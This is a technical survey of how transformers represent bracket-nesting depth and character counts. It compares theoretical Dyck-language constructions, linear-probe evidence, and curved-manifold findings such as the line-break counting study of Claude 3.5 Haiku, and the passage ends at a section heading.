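The depths now lie on a quarter of a circle. For D = 2, the depths 0, 1 and 2 are at 0, 18 and 45 degrees. For D = 10, neighbouring depths are between 5 and 9 degrees apart.

The small constant that real implementations add to the variance interferes with this. With D = 2, a depth of 1 and a constant of 0.00001, normalising the four numbers gives a vector with 58% of the intended length at position 1,000 and 7% at position 10,000. The angle is still correct, but the vectors no longer all lie on one arc.

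The network needs the arc because attention compares positions by dot products. If depth were a single number, the score would be a linear function of the depth at position j, highest at either the deepest or the shallowest position. No choice of weights could make a head at depth 3 score other positions at depth 3 higher than those at both depth 2 and depth 4. On the arc, the dot product of two depth vectors is 1 when the depths are equal and below 1 − 1/(10D²) when they differ.

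The second layer looks for the latest opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. That bracket must still be open. Closing it would have taken the depth below the current level, and getting back up would have required a later opening bracket. The head's score for position j is

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + 2\,o_j + \frac{j}{n},$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The three terms favour equal depth, opening brackets and recent positions. Suppose that D = 2 and the finished string will have six tokens. At position 5 of `([]{}`, where the depth is 1, the scores are:

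| Position | Token | Depth term | Opening term | Recency term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 80.00 | 2 | 0.17 | **82.17** |
| 2 | `[` | 71.55 | 2 | 0.33 | 73.89 |
| 3 | `]` | 80.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 80.50 |
| 4 | `{` | 71.55 | 2 | 0.67 | 74.22 |
| 5 | `}` | 80.00 | 0 | 0.83 | 80.83 |

The head attends to position 1 and copies its type, so the only closing bracket that may come sixth is `)`. The depth is below the limit, so `(`, `[` and `{` are also legal. The string may not end yet, because one bracket is open. (When none is open, the head finds the start token instead, and the network allows the end of the string.)

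The final feed-forward layer and the output layer turn this into predictions. Each bracket type has a binary code of about log₂ k bits. The output layer compares the retrieved code with the code of every closing bracket, and the correct one scores at least 1 higher than the other closing brackets. Opening brackets get the same score as the correct closing bracket if the current depth allows another opening bracket.

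Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but the second layer works as described only if its attention is almost hard. With the scores in the table, soft attention puts 69% of its weight on `(`, 18% on `}` and 13% on `]`. Picking the most recent bracket is a more serious problem, because two opening brackets at the same depth differ in score only by the distance between them divided by n. In a string of 1,000 tokens, that difference can be as small as 0.002, and soft attention would split its weight almost equally between them. Multiplying all the scores by about 6,100 is enough to keep the total error in the attention weights below 1%, according to an error bound from Yang and colleagues. Yao and colleagues let this factor grow slightly faster than n, so the network's parameters depend on the longest string it has to handle.

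Yao and colleagues' generator for unbounded Dyck-k has the same design, with n in place of D. The quarter circle has to hold more than n depths, and the recency term must shrink to j/n³ so that it cannot outweigh a difference in depth. For n = 1,000, two opening brackets at the same depth may differ in score by two billionths. The scores are about 22, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are roughly two millionths apart, so ordinary hardware would round the difference away. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but trained models are unlikely to work this way.

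### Other ways to encode the depth

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same algorithm with a different encoding, in which the first feed-forward layer maps each depth to its own vector, orthogonal to all the others. Depth 3 is then no closer to depth 4 than to depth 9, whereas on Yao and colleagues' arc it is much closer to depth 4. Both encodings let the second head find equal depths.

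Yang and colleagues describe another encoding, for looking up positions, that would also work for depths. The query is $(d_i, 1)$ and the key is $(2d_j, -d_j^2)$, so the score is

$$2d_i d_j - d_j^2 = d_i^2 - (d_i - d_j)^2,$$

which is highest when the depths are equal. The keys lie on a parabola.

| Encoding of depths 0 to D | Coordinates | Shape | Lead of the right depth in the dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
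| Plain number | 1 | line | none for depths in the middle |
| Quarter circle | 2 | arc | more than 1/(10D²) |
| Depth and its square | 2 | parabola | at least 1 |
| Orthogonal vectors | D + 1 | no order | 1 |

A linear probe for depth would do well on all four encodings. It is exact on orthogonal vectors, because it can give each depth's direction its own weight. One direction accounts for 99% of the variance in depth on the quarter circle when D = 10 and all depths from 0 to 10 are equally common. A good linear fit therefore cannot show which encoding a network has. In the model Friedman and colleagues trained, the second layer's keys and queries vary in direction with depth and in length with position, which resembles the rays more than fixed orthogonal vectors.

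Wen and colleagues prove that the second layer can also use uniform attention, instead of looking up the matching bracket, provided the first layer's output depends only on each bracket's type and depth. The value vectors of an opening bracket and its partner cancel in the average. In `([]{}`, for example, `[]` and `{}` cancel, leaving only the contribution of `(`. In general, the result is a sum of one vector per unclosed bracket, scaled down by the length, and layer normalisation removes the scale. A feed-forward network then reads the type of the top bracket on the stack from this sum.

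Wen and colleagues' construction stores the whole stack in one vector, as a distributed code, whereas Yao and colleagues' retrieves a single bracket from the text without storing the stack. Wen and colleagues' construction uses a larger feed-forward network, with six layers of width O(k²D²). Both constructions give perfect predictions for Dyck-(k,D), so a model's accuracy is not enough to tell which one it uses.

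### Cancelling pairs layer by layer

Yao and colleagues also built a recogniser for Dyck-(k,D) that uses D + 1 layers of hard attention and never computes the depth. Each position stores its bracket's type, whether the bracket opens or closes, i/n, and two bits that start at 0. One bit is set to 1 when the bracket is matched, and the other when an error is detected.

In each of the first D layers, a head finds the nearest unmatched bracket to the left. Its score for position j is j/n minus the match bit, so every matched bracket scores below every unmatched one. Another head does the same to the right. The feed-forward layer then checks whether an opening bracket is directly followed by a closing one, ignoring brackets already matched. If so, it marks both as matched if their types agree and as errors otherwise.

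In `([]{})`, layer 1 matches `[]` and `{}`. The outer brackets are now neighbours, and layer 2 matches them. In `([)]`, layer 1 finds `[` next to `)` and marks an error. The last layer accepts the string if it finds no bracket with an error or without a partner. A string that nests more than D deep always leaves some brackets unmatched, so the network rejects it.

The activations are separate bits and do not represent depth along a line or arc. The layer in which a pair gets its match bit depends on how many levels are nested inside the pair, so it does not indicate the pair's depth either. In `(())()`, for example, the last pair gets its match bit in layer 1 although it is at the outermost level. To turn this recogniser into a generator, Yao and colleagues had to add a depth counter, because a generator needs the depth to detect when it has reached the limit.

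A causal language model could not run this algorithm unchanged, because its heads cannot attend to the right. Yao and colleagues also give a recogniser that attends only to the left and needs three layers instead of D + 1. The first layer computes the depth and marks an error if it is negative or above D. For each closing bracket, the second layer finds the latest opening bracket whose depth matches the depth just before the closing bracket, then compares their types. The third layer collects the errors.

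Altabaa and colleagues test models on predicting the legal next tokens because correct predictions are enough to decide whether a string belongs to the language. A string belongs exactly when every token is legal where it appears. A yes-or-no task would also need incorrect strings, and it is hard to design a set that a model cannot reject by some shortcut.

### Layers, memory and precision

Hewitt and colleagues' recurrent network for Dyck-(k,D) keeps the open brackets in its memory vector. Yao and colleagues compare their constructions with it:

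| | Recurrent generator | Two-layer generator | (D+1)-layer recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 2 | D + 1 |
| Numbers stored per token and layer | proportional to D log k | O(log k) | O(log k) |
| Bits per number | constant | O(log n) | O(log n) |
| Running time | proportional to n | proportional to n² | proportional to n² |

With 128 bracket types, each type takes 7 bits, so a full stack at the maximum depth of 15 takes 15 × 7 = 105 bits. The recurrent network has to carry all 105 bits forward, while the two-layer transformer retrieves only one 7-bit type for each prediction. The transformer can therefore use smaller vectors, but it doesn't save total storage, because it also keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens.

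Yao and colleagues prove that no hard-attention network can recognise Dyck-(k,2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n, even with one bracket type. The proof adapts Hahn's method of fixing some symbols until the others no longer affect the output. If each number has p bits and one number encodes the position, the first layer can receive at most (2k + 2)·2^p different inputs. When that is far fewer than n, many positions share the same positional code. One can then place a few brackets so that every head attends only to them, whatever the rest of the string contains.

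The proof places these brackets in complete groups of two or four, such as `()` or `[()]`, so the string can still be correct and its depth stays within two. After the last layer, 99% of the positions are still free and no longer affect the output, so the network misses any error there. Unlike Hahn's theorem, this one applies even at a depth of two, but only if the precision is limited.

Yao and colleagues' proof of the bound ranks vectors by their scores and breaks ties between different vectors in a fixed order, so it does not cover attention that breaks ties by position. The bound is therefore compatible with the result that masked hard attention can recognise every Dyck-(k,D) without positional encodings. In that result, attention picks the rightmost of the tied positions, which identifies the most recent bracket without using any bits.

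### A verified network for Dyck-1

With a single bracket type there is no matching bracket to look up, and the averaging counter does most of the work. Yang and colleagues give a two-layer recogniser for Dyck-1, based on earlier work by Bhattamishra and colleagues, that needs no positional encodings and no layer normalisation. It uses four coordinates at each position:

1. The embedding writes +1 for `(` or −1 for `)`.
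2. A uniform head in the first layer writes the average so far, which is the number of openings minus closings, divided by i.
3. The first feed-forward layer writes an error signal. If the average is negative, the signal is its size, and otherwise it is 0.
4. A uniform head in the second layer writes the average of the error signals so far.

The string is in Dyck-1 if coordinates 2 and 4 are both zero at the last position. This is the same check as in the C-RASP program for Dyck-1, with averages in place of counts. For the invalid string `())(`, the coordinates are:

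| Position | Token | Average | Error signal | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `)` | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | `(` | 0 | 0 | **1/12** |

The third token keeps the average error above zero to the end.

Wang, Wang and Kang (2026), in *An Algebra of Transformers*, verify this construction in a process algebra, a formal system for reasoning about sequences of actions. From the axioms they derive that the network reads a string, outputs coordinates 2 and 4 of the last position, and is ready for the next string. Each operation, such as a uniform average or an addition, is a single symbol in the algebra, so this derivation verifies the order of the operations but not their arithmetic. They give an ordinary proof that both outputs are zero exactly when the string is in Dyck-1. The proof takes only a few lines because an average of nonnegative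 error signals can be zero only if every signal is zero.

The test for zero happens outside the network. In an invalid string of length n, the average error can be as small as 1/n², which is one millionth for 1,000 tokens. A feed-forward layer could turn the two numbers into a yes or no only if its tolerance were smaller than that error, which would require fixing a maximum length in advance.

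## The view that depth is stored along a single direction

The simplest account of how a transformer stores depth is that the residual stream has one direction for it. The activation at a position of depth d would then be

$$h = h_0 + d\,u + \text{(everything else stored there)},$$

with the same vector $u$ at every position. The average activations for depths 0, 1, 2 and so on then lie on a straight line at equal distances.

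This view is a one-dimensional case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum in which each feature contributes a fixed vector multiplied by the feature's value. For a feature like "this text is about cats", the value is roughly how much the text is about cats. For depth, the value would be the number of unclosed brackets.

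Chris Olah notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that an influential 2022 definition of the linear representation hypothesis mixed two claims. The first is that each feature has a single dimension, and the second is that features behave linearly, so that their vectors add up and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Olah considers the second claim more important, and a feature with several dimensions can satisfy it, but the view that depth is stored along a single direction requires both.

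The hypothesis also has a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't linear can be counted as an exception. They conclude that a claim about linear representation can be tested only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

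The hypothesis still has strong defenders. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, each with one direction and one value. From this they derive that larger sparse autoencoders should keep the features that smaller ones find. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features from a dictionary of roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 directions. This is evidence that many features have stable directions, but it doesn't test whether a number such as depth needs only one direction.

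### Why depth suits a direction

Depth is the number of opening tokens minus the number of closing tokens, so it is a linear function of token counts. *Refit the Probe* points out that this makes depth easy to read from any representation that contains those counts.

A head hardly needs training to produce such a representation. Suppose its attention is uniform and its value vectors are $v_($ for an opening bracket and $v_)$ for a closing one. After i tokens with depth d, there have been (i + d)/2 openings and (i − d)/2 closings, so the head's output is

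$$\frac{v_( + v_)}{2} \;+\; \frac{d}{i}\cdot\frac{v_( - v_)}{2}.$$

The first term is constant, and the second moves along a single direction in proportion to d/i. This holds for any two different value vectors, including random ones, and not only for the values +1 and −1.

Bhattamishra and colleagues extended the averaging counter to several bracket types by giving each type its own pair of coordinates, one for its depth divided by i and one for the negative of that. Later studies of transformers build on their experiments with Shuffle-k.

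They then looked inside a transformer trained on Shuffle-2. Different coordinates of the attention output followed the two counters' depth-to-length ratios, with correlations of about 0.99. The attention was close to uniform, and the value vectors of opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. This is the most direct evidence for the view, because it covers how the model computes the ratios as well as the ratios themselves. However, they chose the smallest model that generalised well, from models whose vectors had only 2 to 32 coordinates, and a model that small has little room for a more elaborate encoding.

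Those coordinates also hold d/i rather than d. Such a difference can affect how well a linear probe works. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello in which linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A bracket model could likewise represent d/i along a single direction without doing so for d.

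### Probing for the counters

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Utkarsh Tiwari, Aviral Gupta and Michael Hahn used probes to test for depth itself. They first trained transformers with one layer, four heads and a width of 64 to predict which tokens could legally come next in Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They then trained a separate probe for each bracket type to classify the depth of its stack at each token. The probes ranged from linear classifiers to six-layer networks. The researchers used 8,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens to train the probes and another 2,000 to validate them.

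A flexible probe might succeed by memorising its training data. To check for this, Tiwari and colleagues also trained probes on randomised depth labels. The accuracy with real labels minus the accuracy with randomised ones is called selectivity. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists some of their results for linear probes:

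| Language | Stack | Selectivity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | the only one | 48.8 |
| Shuffle-2 | first | 68.7 |
| Shuffle-4 | first | 83.6 |
| Shuffle-6 | second | 85.8 |

Depth is easier to read when the model has more counters to track. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to each counter changing less often. The Dyck-1 counter changes at every token, while a Shuffle-6 counter changes once every six tokens on average.

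The range of depths probably matters as well. In a string of 50 tokens, a Dyck-1 counter can reach 25, but only about eight tokens change a typical Shuffle-6 counter, so it stays close to zero. If the six bracket types are equally common, the average depth of each stack is at most about 2.1. Some single depth must then account for at least 19% of positions, so a probe that always guessed that depth would be at least 19% accurate. But a selectivity of 85.8 points means that the control probe was at most 14.2% accurate, which is worse than the constant guess. Part of the selectivity therefore comes from how common the shallow depths are.

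As a second check, Tiwari and colleagues used a tool called Tracr to compile a program that recognises Dyck-1 into a transformer, then ran their probes on it. The probes recovered the depth, so the method can find depth in a network built to compute it, but this check does not show how often the method also finds depth in networks that have not learned to track it. An untrained transformer would be a good test, because its attention may be close to uniform, and a uniform head with random value vectors already outputs d/i along one direction. Randomising the labels cannot rule out that the probes would find depth in such a network.

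Tiwari and colleagues make no claim that the model uses the depth their probes read.

### Items on a rank line

The bracket experiments don't explain why training would favour a line over some other shape. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) offers a reason from a different task. One-layer transformers learned a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items from comparisons between neighbours only, such as "A comes before B" and "B comes before C". Singh then tested them on pairs further apart, such as A and C.

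As the models learned to order the distant pairs, the items' embeddings moved towards a line. With 15 items, position along the main axis of the embeddings correlated with true rank at 0.96. The models were also more confident about items that were further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments.

Singh's explanation starts from two assumptions. The model compares items by a score $w \cdot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the embedding of item i and $w$ is a fixed direction of length 1. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours short embeddings. The model then solves

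$$\min \sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot h_{i+1} - w \cdot h_i \ge \gamma,$$

where γ is the smallest gap that separates neighbours reliably. Any part of an embedding perpendicular to $w$ makes it longer without changing its score, so the best solution has no such part and all the items lie on one line. Making any gap larger than γ also adds length, so the items are equally spaced. With five items and γ = 1, they are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

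The experiments fit the first conclusion better than the second. Without weight decay, the embeddings never formed a line. But in the trained models, the items at the ends were further out than equal spacing predicts. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, but the minimisation already accounts for that. A likelier reason is that real training has no fixed γ and balances wider gaps against longer embeddings. Widening an end gap pushes mainly one item outwards, while widening a middle gap pushes many, so the end gaps can grow with a smaller increase in embedding length.

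The line was also temporary, as both the alignment and the accuracy on distant pairs declined with continued training. Singh reports results from the best checkpoint. The argument is about the solution that weight decay favors, but a model may not stay at that solution.

Singh also looked for rank lines in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the digits 0 to 9, the first principal component mostly separated 0 from the other digits, but positions along the second had a correlation of about 0.81 with numerical order. Size words from "tiny" to "gigantic" were also roughly in order. For the months the correlation was 0.41, which twelve randomly placed points would match or exceed about one time in five. Singh expected a weak result for the months because they form a cycle, which a line cannot represent. The directions for the three sets were nearly perpendicular, so the model had no general axis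 for order.

None of these sets involves nesting, so they support the single-direction view of depth only by analogy. The analogy is closest where a model needs to compare depth with a threshold. In Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k, a model only has to check whether a counter is above zero, and a single direction is enough for that. In Dyck-k with several bracket types, attention may have to match equal depths. A dot product can't do this if each depth is stored as a plain number, so storage along a line should be less likely there.

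### Why a readable depth need not lie on a line

Tiwari and colleagues' linear probes are classifiers, which can use many directions. For C possible depths, a probe computes C scores, $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, and picks the depth with the highest score. Adding the same vector to every $w_c$ changes all the scores equally, so only the differences between these vectors affect the choice. At most C − 1 of these differences can be linearly independent, so a probe for depths 0 to 10 can use up to ten directions.

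If depth d did lie on a line, one direction would be enough. The classifier could give each candidate depth c the score 2cd − c², which is highest at c = d. But dividing every score by i leaves the ranking unchanged:

$$\frac{2cd - c^2}{i} = 2c \cdot \frac{d}{i} \;-\; c^2 \cdot \frac{1}{i}.$$

This is a linear function of d/i and 1/i, so a linear classifier can read the exact depth d at every position i from these two numbers, even though no single direction in their plane gives d. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show whether the depths are arranged along a line or as a fan of rays.

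Singh extracts from such a classifier the single direction along which its scores vary most. This does not rule out depth information in the other directions. *Refit the Probe* removed all the directions the first classifier used, and a new probe could still read depth.

A regression that predicts depth as a number is a better test of the view. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* uses one for bracket models, and *H-Probes* (2026) reads depth from one direction in language models that solve tasks with a tree structure. But a regression with a single output always returns a single direction, so the evidence is how well it fits. Even when the fit is very good, depth can lie along a curve, as it does on the quarter circle in Yao and colleagues' construction. The problem is clearer with a half circle.

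Suppose a model places depths 0 to 10 around half a circle, 18 degrees apart. The best linear regression uses only the horizontal coordinate:

| True depth | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate | Regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 2.51 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

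Depths 6 to 10 mirror these values. If all eleven depths are equally common, the regression explains 98% of the variance in depth, and rounding its estimates gives the correct depth for nine of the eleven. A linear classifier would get all eleven right. Yet the points are far from a line. The midpoint between depth 0 and depth 10 is the centre of the circle, one radius away from every depth.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) propose also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the variance in the activations the quantity explains. It explains 100% when the activations lie on a line, and 80% on this half circle. They ran both regressions on small networks whose inputs depended on two known numbers. With 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from both trained and untrained networks.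 In the reverse regression, the numbers explained 99% of the variance after training with strong weight decay, 78% after training without it, and about 20% in untrained networks. As in Singh's experiments, weight decay made the arrangement flatter.

The reverse score measures how much of the variance in the activations depth explains. The residual stream also holds bracket types and positions, so depth would explain only part of that variance even if it lay on a perfect line. Averaging the activations at each depth removes much of this other variation. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) takes a similar approach to arithmetic in language models. It first tests whether the average activations for different values of a concept differ by more than chance, then compares how well a line, a circle, a helix and other shapes fit them. If a linear probe could read depth well, depth would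 pass the first test. The single-direction view also requires a line to fit best, because some counts in language models are easy to read with a linear probe but lie on a curve.

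## The view that counts are stored on curved manifolds

If a model stores counts on a curved manifold, the count alone is enough to locate a point on the curve, but the curve itself spans several dimensions. The idea began with features for dates, and the best evidence for it comes from a language model that counts characters.

### Features that need more than one dimension

A vector with several coordinates may be only a bundle of one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for this. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its vector into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

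- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts are never active together. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Points spread all the way around a circle are irreducible, because a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to be 0, and no rotation removes this dependence. An encoding that gives each nesting depth its own orthogonal vector is reducible, since only one vector is active at a time. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each.

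"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder directions that point in similar ways. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, three of the 1,000 groups contained the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a newer open model, had circles for days and months.

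Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems. They then moved the activation for the named day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 day problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, so having them doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

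The circle holds the day or month named in the question, but the model may do the arithmetic elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When Feucht, Haklay and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The sum also lies on circles, but their periods are numbers that suit decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because moving a month around its circle changes one of the numbers the model adds.

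The positions between the days on the circle also probably don't mean anything. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift slightly towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that moving activations along a fitted curve changes a model's outputs in a matching way. But when Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations steadily around the weekday circle near the start of the network, the output changed in steps, barely moving near each weekday and changing quickly in between. The change was smooth only when they intervened close to the output. Moving halfway to the next day also shifted the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a different direction shifted it by one to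 two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

The days of the week are a weak test of whether models use continuous curves, because there are only seven of them. A character count can take many more values.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the line breaks, a language model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, and the length of the next word. None of these numbers is in the input, because tokens range from a single character to a long word and aren't labeled with their length.

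In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line must break. For larger tests, they rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model predicted the breaks reliably from the third line on.

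Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 separately for each character count from 1 to 150. If the averages lay on a straight line, one direction would hold all the variance between them, but it took six to hold 95%. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a corkscrew in the first three directions and has a more complicated twist in the other three. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, but this accuracy does not establish that the model stores the count along a single direction.

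The researchers also found ten features that represent the count in a crosscoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each is active over a limited range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The ranges get wider as the count increases. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when a mammal is at a particular place.

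The count is approximate. A classifier trained with one output for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of about 5 characters.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. In the first, the researchers removed it from the activations of one early layer. The predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. In the second, they replaced the count of 42 in the main example with other counts. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, the edited activation is

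$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They made this edit at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, keeping the two counts consistent by setting them six characters apart. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when restricted to the six dimensions. It is stronger evidence than the ablation because it moves the model's behaviour towards a chosen value instead of only damaging it.

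Neither experiment tests whether the curve has to bend, because replacing one average with another would also work if the averages lay on a line. The reasons to think the bending matters come from geometry and from the attention heads that read the curve.

### Why a curve is useful

One reason to store counts on a curve is that they must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise. If 150 counts lie on a line, either the vectors for high counts become very long or the gaps between counts become very small. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it leaves only differences in angle. A line spans less than 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so neighbouring counts are at most 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve can keep turning into new dimensions, which keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts further apart.

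At the other extreme, giving every count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. The six-dimensional curve is a compromise between the two extremes.

This compromise leaves a visible trace, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They explain it with a toy example. Take points evenly spaced around a circle, and look for vectors in which each point is similar to its close neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. With as many dimensions as points this is easy. With only five, the best approximation keeps the five largest components of the matrix of similarities. For a circle, these are a constant, a sine and cosine that complete one cycle around the circle, and a sine and cosine that complete two. If each point should resemble only its very closest neighbours, the vector at angle φ is approximately

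$$v(\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\varphi,\ \sqrt2\sin\varphi,\ \sqrt2\cos2\varphi,\ \sqrt2\sin2\varphi\big),$$

and the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

$$v(\varphi)\cdot v(\varphi+\theta) = \tfrac15\,(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos2\theta).$$

| Angle between the points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 104° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity wanted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
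| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again on the far side of the circle. The same thing happens in signal processing when a sharp pulse is built from too few frequencies. Extra dimensions make the peak narrower. In three dimensions, the similarity would not reach zero until 120 degrees.

In Haiku, the average activations, the probe directions and the feature directions all have this pattern of falling and rising similarity. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. Ringing is therefore a sign that many ordered values share a few dimensions, not that the quantity is cyclic.

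The other reason to store counts on a curve is that a linear map can move points along it. In the toy example, adding a fixed angle to φ rotates the first sine and cosine pair by that angle and the second pair by twice that angle. The same matrix does this for every point. An attention head can use such a matrix to compare two counts that should differ by a fixed amount. Storing counts as plain numbers would not allow this comparison, just as it would not let a head match equal depths.

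A curve can bend a great deal without allowing this kind of sliding. The simulated curves generally don't allow it, but Haiku's does. Haiku's curve is also close to a combination of sine waves, which explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, the best possible directions for explaining variance.

### From token lengths to a line break

Haiku builds the count out of token lengths. The average embeddings for tokens of 1 to 14 characters already form a rough circle with an extra ripple. Several heads in the first layer then estimate how far the current token is from the last line break.

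Each of these heads attends to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points, one of them after about four tokens. Since tokens average about four characters, that head writes an estimate of roughly 16 characters while it attends to the line break, and a higher estimate after it switches. It also adjusts the estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

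The output of each layer-0 head lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Suppose one head's output grows over the first 50 characters and then levels off, and another head's output then starts to grow in a different direction. The sum moves along the first direction and then turns towards the second. A single head could not produce this turn, because its output is a weighted average of its inputs and can curve only as much as they do. Five layer-0 heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six layer-1 heads, which refine the first estimate, raises it to 0.97.

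The model then compares the count with the line width, which it stores on another curve at the line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. Ringing produces some false matches further away, but the softmax gives them little weight.

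A single boundary head can't precisely determine how many characters remain, since one such head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Three heads in the same layer use different offsets. One is most informative for 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 remaining characters, another for 10 to 20, and the third for 5 to 15. The sum of their outputs traces a curve with evenly spaced points, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. This curve may need fewer dimensions than the one for the character count because it covers fewer than 40 values.

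The researchers also disrupted these heads using `@@`, which marks a place in code diffs where the count should restart. When they inserted it into the main example without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to `@@`, and the model became much less likely to predict a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more, which is evidence that these heads contribute to it.

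Finally, the model has to determine whether the next word fits. Near the end of the network, it represents the number of remaining characters, r, and the length of the next word, l, in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both representations are only slightly curved. If r lies along one axis and l along another, the points where they are equal form a straight boundary between the cases where the model should start a new line of text and those where it should continue the current one. In the main example, l is 10 and r is 8, so the word doesn't fit.

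Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations in three dimensions and tested it on real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a random position where a line break comes next above a random position where one doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's predictions of the next word rather than from its counting.

Haiku therefore stores counts in different shapes at different stages. In early layers, where heads have to match one count with another, the curve is strongly bent, which supports the curved view. In late layers, the model only has to check which of two small numbers is larger, and the curve is nearly straight, which is close to the single-direction view.

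### Reproductions in open models

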